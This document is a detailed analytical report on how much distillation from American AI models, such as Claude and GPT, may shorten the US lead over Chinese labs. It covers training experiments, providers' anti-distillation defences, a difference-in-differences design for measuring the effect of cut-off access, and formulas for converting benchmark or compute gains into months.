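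*When Does Reasoning Matter?* (2025) also finds that the benefit depends on model size. Training on reasoning traces can raise larger models above the level where ordinary instruction training stops helping, but small models often struggle to learn a large teacher's reasoning. The gains were concentrated in mathematics, other reasoning-heavy tasks, and open-ended questions, and were much smaller or inconsistent on general multiple-choice tests. An experiment that tested only mathematics would therefore overstate the gain in a model's overall capability, and most of the experiments above tested mainly mathematics.

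Using small students biases the results the other way, toward overstating how much distillation would help a flagship model, because a flagship already has much of the knowledge that a 4-billion-parameter model could gain from GPT-5.6 Luna.

Academic experiments also stop early. Javaheri and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on four chips and limited each response to 2,048 tokens. Agents working on real software problems may produce hundreds of times as much text. A head start that lasts through a short run could vanish over thousands of steps, or it could grow if the student with a teacher starts solving hard tasks early and learns from those successes.

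Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would help estimate how much the teacher adds to a flagship model. If it adds 8 points at 4 billion parameters, 5 at 30 billion and 2 at 200 billion, it probably adds little to a flagship. But three results are too few to extrapolate reliably to a model fourteen times larger than the biggest one tested.

Matching the difficulty of tasks may be better than matching the size of models. A flagship that solves 1% of research-level physics problems in some ways resembles a 4-billion-parameter model that solves 1% of secondary-school competition problems. Researchers could measure how much a teacher helps small models at each initial success rate, then apply the results to tasks where the flagship has the same rate. This assumes that success rate matters more than size, which they could check by comparing a 4-billion-parameter model with a 30-billion-parameter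 one at equal rates.

### Who could run the missing arms

The published comparisons cover different parts of the design:

| Experiment | No outside teacher | Open-weight teacher | Closed model's outputs | Reinforcement learning after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 paper | Yes | R1 | No | No |
| Javaheri and colleagues, main comparison | Yes | Qwen2.5-14B | No | Up to 3 billion parameters |
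| Kopiczko and colleagues | Untrained student only | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna | None reported |
| OpenAI | None reported | None reported | Visible answers and exact traces | Yes |

OpenAI could fill the experiment's gaps most easily. It already has the base model, the problems and the reinforcement learning, and would only need to train two more student models, one with no outside teacher and one taught by a public model such as Kimi K3. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can supply their own models' exact traces without anyone having to extract them. Both want the US government to act against distillation, so their results would be more convincing if they registered the experiment in advance and let an independent group choose the tests.

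Microsoft has already trained a large model without an outside teacher, so it would need only one more run to get a comparison at a scale that no university can reach. It could take the same base model, fine-tune it briefly on another model's solutions and repeat the reinforcement learning. Using an open-weight teacher would avoid any dispute over terms of service. The run would be expensive, but Microsoft could stop it early, because the first part of the learning curve would already show how much of a head start the teacher had given.

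Thinking Machines Lab could repeat Inkling's post-training without the initial examples from Kimi K2.5. That would measure how much a Chinese open-weight model contributed to an American one. The same method would measure Claude's contribution to Kimi.

Universities can afford the small version, but the providers' terms of service are an obstacle. A provider could give researchers written permission and free access. Government institutes could help with permission and computing. Staff at the UK's AISI helped Javaheri and colleagues obtain computing time, some of it on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer at the University of Bristol. With more computing time, a similar team could move from models with 3 billion parameters to models with 30 billion or more.

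Only a follower lab can run the experiment on its own flagship model. Moonshot has Kimi K3's base model, practice tasks and training code. If Moonshot didn't distil Claude, it could support its denial by publishing how well K3 learns from the company's own data. If it did distil Claude, it could remove Claude's answers from the fine-tuning set and repeat the post-training, but publishing the result would mean admitting the distillation. Comparing the two versions after only a tenth of the reinforcement learning would cost less, and would show how large the early advantage was but not whether it lasted.

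## What happens when access is cut off

If distillation has erased months of the American lead, the gap should widen when Chinese labs lose access to Claude and GPT. It should widen most for the labs that collected the most answers, and in the skills they asked about. The cutoff is a natural experiment because it is imposed for other reasons and affects some labs more than others, which lets outsiders compare them. Unlike the small-scale training experiments, it involves flagship models.

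The change in access began in the second half of 2026. By late November, few models trained entirely since then could have come out, and the supply of chips to Chinese labs had also changed.

### A ban and two sets of defences

At a July 2026 meeting of ByteDance's AI division, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, announced his ban on distilling other companies' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost, as relayed by AI Under Heaven, paraphrased him as saying that a lab that copies Claude can at best keep closing the gap. Zhang evidently believes that distillation helps a lab catch up, but he didn't say by how many months.

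The July ban may have changed little. AI Under Heaven adds that ByteDance has had a policy against distilling closed-weight models since 2023. If staff followed that policy, the ban stopped them only from distilling open-weight models. Zhang's mention of Claude, a closed-weight model, raises some doubt about whether staff followed it, although he may have been describing rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences over the same period. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, that it had stopped a campaign dating back to the first week of July to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Anthropic put new limits on API accounts created from 31 August, and on 24 September it began charging for some of the requests it blocks, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

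On 12 October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that "early evidence" suggested its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a narrower version of the claim, that 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens were extracted than before.

Anthropic measured this itself, on its own platform, and no independent auditor has checked the result. The company also had a reason to look well defended, because it published its prospectus for investors two weeks later. But The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company says it turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and that the defences cost it significant revenue. A company would be unlikely to give up that revenue for defences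 it thought were useless.

The figure would also overstate the fall if Anthropic now detects a smaller share of the extraction. Suppose distillers used to take 100 billion reasoning tokens a month and Anthropic detected 80 billion of them. After the change they take 20 billion, but the remaining operators are the most careful ones, so Anthropic detects only 4 billion. Anthropic would report a fall of 95% when the true fall was 80%.

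On 20 November, OpenAI published results from an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract hidden reasoning. For reasoning from an earlier request, the success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. For reasoning from the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The results pool six attacking models, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*. At these rates, extracting reasoning from an earlier request would take about 500 attempts per success, up from about two.

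This test measures how well the defences resist OpenAI's own attackers, not how much data any Chinese lab obtained before or after the change. Real distillers may be more skilful or find new approaches. OpenAI also changed the model and the safeguards at the same time.

Some support comes from employees of Chinese AI companies, who told The Information that obtaining the full reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible. The South Korean broadcaster SBS relays this in *우리는 끝났다"…미국의 칩·토큰 차단에 중국 AI 개발 정체*.

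Both companies' figures mainly concern hidden reasoning, and customers can still see the models' answers. In OpenAI's student experiment, the student trained on exact traces lost its advantage at smaller compute budgets after further training. A follower that loses 99% of the reasoning traces may therefore lose much less than 99% of the benefit of distillation.

Even if a lab lost most of its access, it could still collect a lot of data. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges from May to July to Alibaba. If that number fell by 90 to 99%, Alibaba would still collect between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges every three months.

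The answers may also get worse without becoming fewer, which a count of exchanges would not show. According to SBS, Chinese developers told The Information that American models now give shallower answers to questions that look like distillation, or pass those questions to a weaker model.

### Early signs in China

On 24 November, 36Kr quoted a researcher at a large Chinese technology company as saying that, with the new defences, a team may need ten attempts to get useful training data that once took one, and then has to filter and clean it. unwire.hk, which relays the article, notes that the original has since disappeared from the web.

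If labs kept making the same number of attempts, needing ten attempts instead of one would match the lower end of Anthropic's range. But a tenfold rise in price need not delay a lab much. The teacher model's text for the small training experiment would cost $400,000 instead of $40,000, which is still little compared with the cost of training a flagship model. The delay depends more on how quickly the lab can replace closed accounts and check the text it receives.

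The nine-month figure that circulated in late November is an internal DeepSeek estimate, according to SBS, which cites a single source who spoke to The Information. DeepSeek's gap with the best American models, now three to six months, could grow to nine months if distillation from American models became completely impossible, according to the estimate.

That amounts to an estimate that distillation erases three to six months of the lead (9 − 6 = 3 and 9 − 3 = 6). It seems to be the only public figure of this kind from inside a follower lab, and DeepSeek's staff should know how much they depend on American models. But it comes from one anonymous source, without a method or a date by which the gap would reach nine months. It also assumes a complete block, which would include Google's and Meta's models as well as Claude and GPT.

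The estimate also depends on how the gap is measured. CAISI had already put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring, before the new defences, so by its measure a nine-month gap would be hardly any change.

Tom's Hardware compares the nine-month figure with a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It discusses chip controls and distillation together as reasons the gap might grow. The DeepSeek estimate, as SBS reports it, is only about distillation.

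The clearest sign of an actual delay is at Z.ai, which had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so when Reuters reported on it on the 26th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites one person familiar with the matter who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year.

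GLM-5.5 slipped from November to the end of December, a delay of one or two months, and the safeguards explain only part of it. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November. A model that much larger could run late for ordinary engineering reasons. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If independent tests confirm that, the delay to GLM-5.5 may have done little harm to the company's position.

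Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects a much longer delay if it loses all its overseas computing, with the interval between its major releases growing from six months to twelve or more. One person estimated that Kimi K4 would then come out around the middle of 2027. This forecast is about chips, so it can't be added to the effect of distillation. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), a person familiar with the company said that the safeguards had also slowed its work, but didn't say by how much.

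### What else changed in the autumn

The new American rule on computing took effect on 19 November. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, data centres outside the United States now need a licence to give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s. *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026) adds that the United States is also introducing licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Existing providers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

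Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents chips and prefers overseas suppliers. Cornelißen cites The Information's report that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Moonshot has withdrawn from a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to SBS. Z.ai is less exposed because, as Constantin reports, it has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

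Reuters reports that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Claude and GPT have become harder to use. Its future gap will therefore not show how a lab fares without distillation. If Gemini is nearly as good a teacher as Claude, Moonshot could lose a few weeks when Anthropic blocks it, but several months if every American company did so.

Other changes could also distort a simple comparison of the gap before and after the restrictions:

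| Change | How it could mislead | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Labs still hold answers they collected earlier | The loss appears late | Wait for models whose training began after the restrictions |
| American labs release stronger models | The gap in points grows even if the gap in months does not | Measure the gap in months |
| Index publishers change their tests | Scores move although the models have not changed | Score every model on one fixed version |
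| Chinese labs train much larger models | A late release looks like a loss of data | Compare labs that are making similar changes |
| Labs release less often | The gap between releases grows | Report the gap at release and the monthly average separately |

Stockpiled answers could stay useful long after Anthropic closes the account that collected them, since a good solution to a programming problem remains good training data. But answers from older Claude models can't teach a student model what only newer ones can do, so the stockpile should lose value as frontier models improve.

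A lab's gap behind the frontier grows by one month for every month in which it releases nothing, so the average gap depends on the interval between releases. Suppose each new model arrives five months behind the frontier. If the lab releases every six months, its gap rises from 5 to 11 months before the next release and averages 8. If it releases every twelve months, the gap rises from 5 to 17 and averages 11. The average is three months larger even though each new model is as close to the frontier as before. A chip shortage could lengthen the interval, and so raise the average gap, without any change in distillation.

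Losing a teacher suddenly is also different from never having had one. A commentator on X, as described by unwire.hk, argued that some Chinese teams had spent so much on distillation that they would find other parts of their research had fallen behind. If so, the gap could at first widen by more than distillation had erased, because a lab that had never distilled would have built those parts years ago. The excess should shrink as the lab that lost access catches up.

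### Comparing heavy and light distillers

A method called difference-in-differences can remove changes that affect every lab equally. An analyst sorts follower labs into heavy and light distillers using evidence from before the restrictions, measures how much each group's gap changed, and subtracts:

effect = (heavy after − heavy before) − (light after − light before).

Suppose that after the restrictions, the heavy distillers' average gap grows from 5 months to 8 and the light distillers' from 7 to 8.5. The light distillers lost little access, so their 1.5-month increase presumably comes from chips or a faster frontier. The estimated effect of the restrictions is the heavy distillers' 3-month increase minus that 1.5 months, or 1.5 months.

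This works only if the two groups' gaps would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The chip rule threatens that assumption, because a heavy distiller such as Moonshot may also depend more on rented chips. Separating the skills that labs targeted from those they didn't can help. In this invented example, all gaps are in months:

| Group and skills | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
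| Heavy distillers, targeted skills | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Heavy distillers, other skills | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Light distillers, targeted skills | 6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Light distillers, other skills | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The heavy distillers fell back 2.5 months more than the light ones in the targeted skills (4 − 1.5), but only half a month more in other skills (1.5 − 1). If a chip shortage caused that half-month and affected all skills equally, the loss of answers accounts for the remaining two months.

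Two months could be too low because distillation also frees chips for other work, so losing Claude's answers may account for some of the half-month setback in other skills. It could be too high if the targeted skills need the most computing. Training an agent to write software takes a great deal of reinforcement learning, so a lab that loses its chips might fall back further in coding than in general knowledge.

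Comparing Z.ai with Moonshot is one way to check this. Anthropic has accused both of distillation, but the chip rule should hurt Moonshot more. If the two lose ground equally in the skills they targeted, chips are probably not the main cause. If Moonshot loses much more ground, chips are a strong candidate.

Sorting labs into heavy and light distillers is difficult. Anthropic's counts suggest that Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude heavily, but a lab with little Claude traffic may have relied on GPT or bought transcripts. ByteDance is the obvious light distiller if it followed its 2023 policy, but it changed its rules in July. Sorting mistakes shrink the estimate. If the true effect is two months and a quarter of the supposedly light labs are actually heavy, the estimate would be only 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 months.

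The cutoff may also hurt light distillers indirectly. A lab that trains on the outputs of Alibaba's or Moonshot's open-weight models will have a weaker teacher if those models stop improving. The light group would then fall behind too, and the subtraction would understate the effect.

The analyst should also list the skills each lab allegedly targeted before seeing the new scores. Anthropic's accusations point to cyber skills for Z.ai and agent tasks for Alibaba. Without lists fixed in advance, the analyst could easily label whichever skill declined as the targeted one.

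Researchers can check the method by pretending that the restrictions began earlier, say in January 2026, and repeating the calculation with models released before the real change. The result should be close to zero. If it is two months, the groups were already moving apart and the method can't be trusted to measure the later change.

### How many releases the test needs

The test needs more than one or two new models, because a single release can be unusually good or bad. Let σ be the typical random variation in the gap from one release to another, and n the number of releases in each group before the restrictions and again after them. The standard error of the estimated effect is then

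2σ / √n.

Suppose σ is 1.5 months. That is an assumption, but a modest one, since the estimate for Kimi K3 alone varied from 4.4 to 6.1 months with the method of calculation. An effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors in size for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. With four heavy and four light distillers, the requirements would be:

| True effect | Releases per group, before and after | Releases per lab after the change | Time with a release every 3 months | Time with a release every 6 months |
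|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 2 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 2 months | 18 | 5 | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 month | 71 | 18 | 4.5 years | 9 years |

These times are optimistic. Successive models from one lab often share a base model and training data, so two of them provide less evidence than two independent observations. Subtracting the change in other skills could also double the number of releases needed. There may not be four light distillers in China that release comparable models. Followers elsewhere could be added to the group, but they don't face the chip rule, so they would only help account for changes at the frontier.

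Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施*. That is one major release every six months. The interval is closer to three months if smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are included, but such an update might draw mostly on data from before September.

Models released this winter will have had little exposure to the chip rule, but their developers will have used plenty of old answers. Waiting for models released from spring 2027 would reduce that problem, but by then the chip rule will have had its full effect. If the clean period starts in spring, the test could detect a three-month effect by autumn 2027 at the earliest. A one-month effect would probably be too small to distinguish from noise before conditions changed again.

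Outsiders can collect the benchmark scores, at least for models with public weights or interfaces, but they can't tell how much access each follower lab really lost. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could help by publishing monthly totals of the use they detect from each follower lab, before and after the restrictions, with an estimate of how much they miss. Only the follower labs know when they collected their data and which teacher models they switched to.

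There would be strong evidence against a large effect if the heavy distillers lost most of their access and used up their stockpiles, but a year later their gap in targeted skills had grown no more than the light distillers' gap. With eight releases per group in each period, the margin of error would be about two months either way. An estimate of zero would be hard to reconcile with the three to six months implied by DeepSeek's internal estimate, but a gain of one month would remain possible.

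A gap that grew equally in targeted and other skills would also be evidence against a large effect, as would one that began to grow only after overseas data centres stopped serving Chinese labs in February. Either pattern would suggest that reduced access to chips was the cause. If Moonshot kept pace after replacing Claude with Gemini, Claude itself would have contributed little, but distilling American models as a whole might still have saved Moonshot many months.

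If the effect were large, heavy distillers would lose several months more ground than light ones, mainly in the skills they had targeted, and Z.ai would do so even if it had enough Chinese chips. The loss would grow as the answers they had already collected became less useful, and it would be smaller for labs that had found another strong teacher.

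## From a measured gain to a number of months

The cutoff may not yield a usable estimate before autumn 2027. Until then, anyone who wants an estimate in months has to rely on expert judgement or convert a gain in test scores or in compute into time.

### The estimates in circulation

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that China's lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times. If so, distillation would be erasing slightly less than three to six months of the lead. The article doesn't explain how he reached the estimate or whether it assumes that the labs could still distil from open-weight models.

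ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* relays a more explicit argument from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Leading American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP expects this advantage alone to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past. It estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with models distilled from R1, that distillation erases about 6.5 months of that lead.

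IFP's estimate also implies that the gap would double without distillation, but it may not be independent of Khan's, because he co-wrote another IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). At least DeepSeek's internal estimate of three to six months comes from different people.

On IFP's numbers, distillation accounts for almost all the time that followers make up. Subtracting the 6.5 months saved by distillation from the 13-month compute advantage gives 6.5 months, the gap reported in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. But followers can also make up for scarce compute by copying published ideas or training towards public benchmarks. If those methods save two months, either distillation saves only 4.5 or the compute advantage is worth more than 13. IFP's August report puts the lag at around 8 months, which would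 leave 5 months for distillation and the other methods combined.

Epoch AI gave its estimate in compute rather than time. In April 2026 it guessed, with low confidence, that distillation could bring a lab very close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

Nathan Lambert of Interconnects may be right that distillation's effect would be hard to measure as a time gap, because a steady benefit doesn't change how fast a follower's scores rise. If distillation makes every Moonshot model 4 points better, Moonshot's trend line is higher but no steeper, and outsiders can't see where the line would have been without distillation.

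scaling01 looked for a change in speed anyway, hoping to date the start of large-scale distillation. Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since somewhere between August and October 2025. scaling01 does not consider this a particularly good estimate, and notes that it looked only at the two fastest-growing Chinese labs.

Other estimates assume that China loses more than distillation. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States in any way, which also rules out stealing secrets, copying techniques and buying older training data at a discount. Anthropic has suggested that a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if the United States stops both distillation and the evasion of chip controls. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* predicts a lead of years if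 China also loses access to American chipmaking tools.

| Estimate | Claim | Months erased by distillation | What the counterfactual removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | A lag of 3 to 6 months could almost double | Just under 3 to 6 | Distillation, with no alternative stated |
| IFP, as relayed by ChinaTalk | Distillation recovers half of a 13-month lead | 6.5 | Distillation that the teacher's owner forbids |
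| DeepSeek, internal | A lag of 3 to 6 months could grow to 9 | 3 to 6 | All distillation from American models |
| Epoch AI | Compute savings of several times, probably not ten | None given | Not stated |
| Lambert | Not easy to measure as a time gap | None given | Not stated |
| ChinaTalk | A lag of 6 to 7 months would be 13 to 14 | Not separated | Every way of following American labs |
| Anthropic | A lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible | Not separated | Distillation and evasion of chip controls |
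| CFR | A lead of years | Not separated | Access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools |

The three estimates that isolate distillation all fall between about 3 and 6.5 months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one has no published method, one comes from a single anonymous source, and the third depends on converting compute to time.

### Converting index points

If an experiment measures the gain in points on an index such as the ECI, the conversion is

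months = 12 × gain / yearly rise.

According to Epoch AI, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a 4-point gain equals 3.4 months of progress, compared with 4.8 months if the frontier rose by 10 points a year.

Nobody has published such a gain for a flagship model, so the 4 points are only an example. The training experiments report percentages on individual tests, and equal percentages don't convert into equal numbers of points. Under the ECI's formula, a model that moves from score p to score q on a benchmark with slope a has gained

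[ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / a

points of capability. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 60% takes 4.1 points, and going from 90% to 95% takes 7.5. At 14 points a year, the first improvement is worth 3.5 months and the second 6.4, although the second looks half as large. Both figures also assume that the model improved equally at everything else, which is unlikely if it learned from Claude's answers in one field.

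### Converting compute

The other conversion uses effective compute, the amount of computing multiplied by any gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it grows by g^(t/12) in t months. A k-fold saving is worth the time this growth takes to reach k, so

months = 12 × ln k / ln g.

IFP's figures imply a value for g. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, then g = 16^(12/13), or about 13. A slightly higher value of 15 would result if labs used five times as much compute each year and their algorithms became three times as efficient. The table uses 15 as its middle case, with 5 for a world where only the amount of compute grows and 30 for one where algorithms improve twice as much:

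| Compute saving (k) | Months at g = 5 | Months at g = 15 | Months at g = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 10 times | 17.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |

Under the formula, IFP's figure of 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold compute saving, which is consistent with Epoch AI's guess that the saving is several-fold. But the two figures are not fully independent, because both rely partly on the models distilled from R1.

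For those students, the saving depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA, a science test, and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. At g = 15, a threefold saving is worth 4.9 months and a hundredfold saving 20.4, so the choice of test alone could change the estimate by more than 15 months.

For broader evidence, Epoch AI looked at OpenAI's "mini" models, which plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. This comparison is an imperfect guide to what Moonshot gains from Claude. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but that doesn't translate directly into a saving in training compute. OpenAI can also give its students the teacher's full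 token probabilities, which it withholds from competitors.

IFP's 13 months also depend heavily on the compute ratio. An older breakdown in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States five times China's compute, but argues that the compute available to a single project matters more. It puts OpenAI at 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek at barely 1%. At IFP's growth rate, a tenfold advantage implies a lead of 10.8 months and a fivefold advantage only 7.5. If the observed gap is 6.5 months, distillation would have erased just one month of the lead implied by a fivefold advantage.

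### Whose pace to use

The yearly rises of 14 and 10 points in the first conversion could both be right for the same follower. Suppose it scores 150 on 1 December and would have scored 146 without distillation. The frontier, rising by 14 points a year, took 3.4 months to get from 146 to 150, so without distillation the follower's backward gap on that date would have been 3.4 months longer. If the follower improved by only 10 points a year without distillation, it would have needed another 4.8 months to reach 150. Distillation has therefore erased 3.4 months of the lead as of 1 December and brought the follower's model forward by 4.8 months.

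Outsiders can look up the frontier's pace in published scores, but nobody can observe how fast a follower would improve without distillation. scaling01 finds that Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year and Z.ai gains 16.2. If they distil, those rates already include the benefit.

That unknown pace affects the lead as well as the delay, because it determines what the follower would have scored without distillation. Perhaps distillation gave Moonshot a single boost of 4 points, and Moonshot would have improved just as fast without it. Or perhaps distillation supplies 4 of Moonshot's 13.8 points every year. In that case, Moonshot would be 8 points lower after two years without distillation, and distillation would have erased 6.9 months of the lead instead of 3.4. An experiment on one model can't distinguish these cases if the model's base model and other training data already contain gains from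 earlier distillation.

The same applies to compute. A lab that can't get enough chips might increase its effective compute only fivefold a year while the frontier's grows fifteenfold. A threefold saving would then erase 4.9 months of the lead but bring the lab's own model forward by 8.2 months. The 4.9-month figure measures how much of its lead America has lost, but predicting how dangerous a Chinese model will be next spring requires the 8.2-month figure.

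The frontier's pace may also have changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the evaluation group METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. However, Fist and colleagues noted in August that Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent speedup.

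If the frontier now rises by 28 points a year, a gain of 4 points equals only 1.7 months of progress. The follower gains as much capability from distillation as before, but the frontier now makes the same gain in half the time. The estimate of months erased could therefore fall because American labs have sped up, rather than because their defences have worked.

### How the errors combine

Estimating how many months a real lab gains from distillation means multiplying several uncertain numbers. The first is the points a model gains immediately after distillation, corrected for how much teacher data the lab actually used. This is multiplied by the share of the gain that survives reinforcement learning, the share that no other source could have supplied, and a correction for the choice of benchmark. Dividing the result by the yearly rise in benchmark score and multiplying by 12 gives months.

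If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. When each input could be wrong by a factor f in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor F, where

ln F = √(sum of (ln f)² over all inputs).

The example below uses invented values for all six inputs. The middle values give 12 × 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 14, or 1.7 months. With every input uncertain, F is about 6, and the range is 0.3 to 10.3 months. The last column shows how the range changes if researchers determine one input exactly and its middle value is correct.

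| Input | Middle value | Could be wrong by a factor of | Range in months if known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain immediately after distillation | 8 points | 2 | 0.3 to 9.0 |
| Correction for the amount of teacher data | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 10.0 |
| Share of the gain left after reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 to 5.4 |
| Share that other sources could not supply | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 9.0 |
| Correction for the choice of benchmark | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 10.0 |
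| Yearly rise of the frontier | 14 points | 1.4 | 0.3 to 10.0 |

Reinforcement learning matters most here. A factor of 4 may even be too small, because Javaheri and colleagues found in their comparison that the teacher's lasting contribution ranged from 2% of the initial gain to more than twice that gain. Beren (2026) agrees with Lambert that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, which describes practice at the AI company Zyphra and in China. If the surviving share were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the middle estimate would fall from 1.7 months to about ten days.

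The example assumes diminishing returns from teacher data, with ten times as many answers raising the gain by only 40%. An estimate of how many of Claude's answers a lab trained on could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but under this assumption the error hardly affects the result. If the gain instead grew in proportion to the number of answers, this uncertainty would outweigh all the others, and the range would widen to between three days and two and a half years. Training runs with different amounts of data would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

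Specifying the counterfactual removes part of the uncertainty about substitutes. In a world without outside teachers, the lab can't switch to an open-weight model, so the share it can't replace is closer to 1 and the middle estimate roughly doubles to 3.4 months. The lab could still turn to human experts. If Beren is right that Chinese experts could supply data as good as what Western data brokers provide, the lab would mainly need more money, and the months it lost would depend on how quickly it could recruit.

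A benchmark index may give too much or too little weight to the skills that the lab distilled, and every index score has a margin of error. scaling01's preliminary ECI score for Kimi K3 has a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That width of 4.3 points is larger than the example gain of 4 points, and equals about 3.7 months at 14 points a year. Testing two versions of one model on the same questions would cancel much of this error, which is a good reason to prefer a controlled experiment to a comparison between labs.

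Knowing the frontier's yearly rise exactly would barely narrow the range. Fixing the initial gain, the surviving share and the irreplaceable share together would narrow it to 1.0–3.1 months, even if the other three inputs stayed as uncertain as before.

These calculations could still be too optimistic, because the errors may not be independent. A lab entering a new field may gain a lot from its first examples, keep much of that gain through reinforcement learning and have few other sources. All three inputs would then be high together, so their errors would not cancel. Because the calculation multiplies positive numbers, it also leaves out the possibility that dependence on a teacher eventually slows a lab down.

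### Release dates

Even a perfectly measured gain can be converted into the wrong number of months, because labs release models at intervals. For example, the frontier might reach 150 points on 1 August, 154 on 1 December and 158 on 1 April, with no releases in between. An analyst would date a follower's model by the first frontier model that scored at least as high.

If distillation raises the follower's score from 154.5 to 157.5, the matching model is April's both before and after, so the three-point gain seems to erase no time. A one-point gain from 153.5 to 154.5, however, changes the matching model from December's to April's and seems to erase four months.

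The follower's release schedule can also distort the result. Distillation may let Moonshot finish training three weeks early, but if the company keeps its planned launch date, the public sees no difference. Or those three weeks may be just enough to get a new skill into this release instead of one six months later.

Fitting a trend line or averaging over a dozen releases smooths out these jumps. Either method can describe a lab's record over a year or two, but neither shows how much time distillation saved on a particular model.
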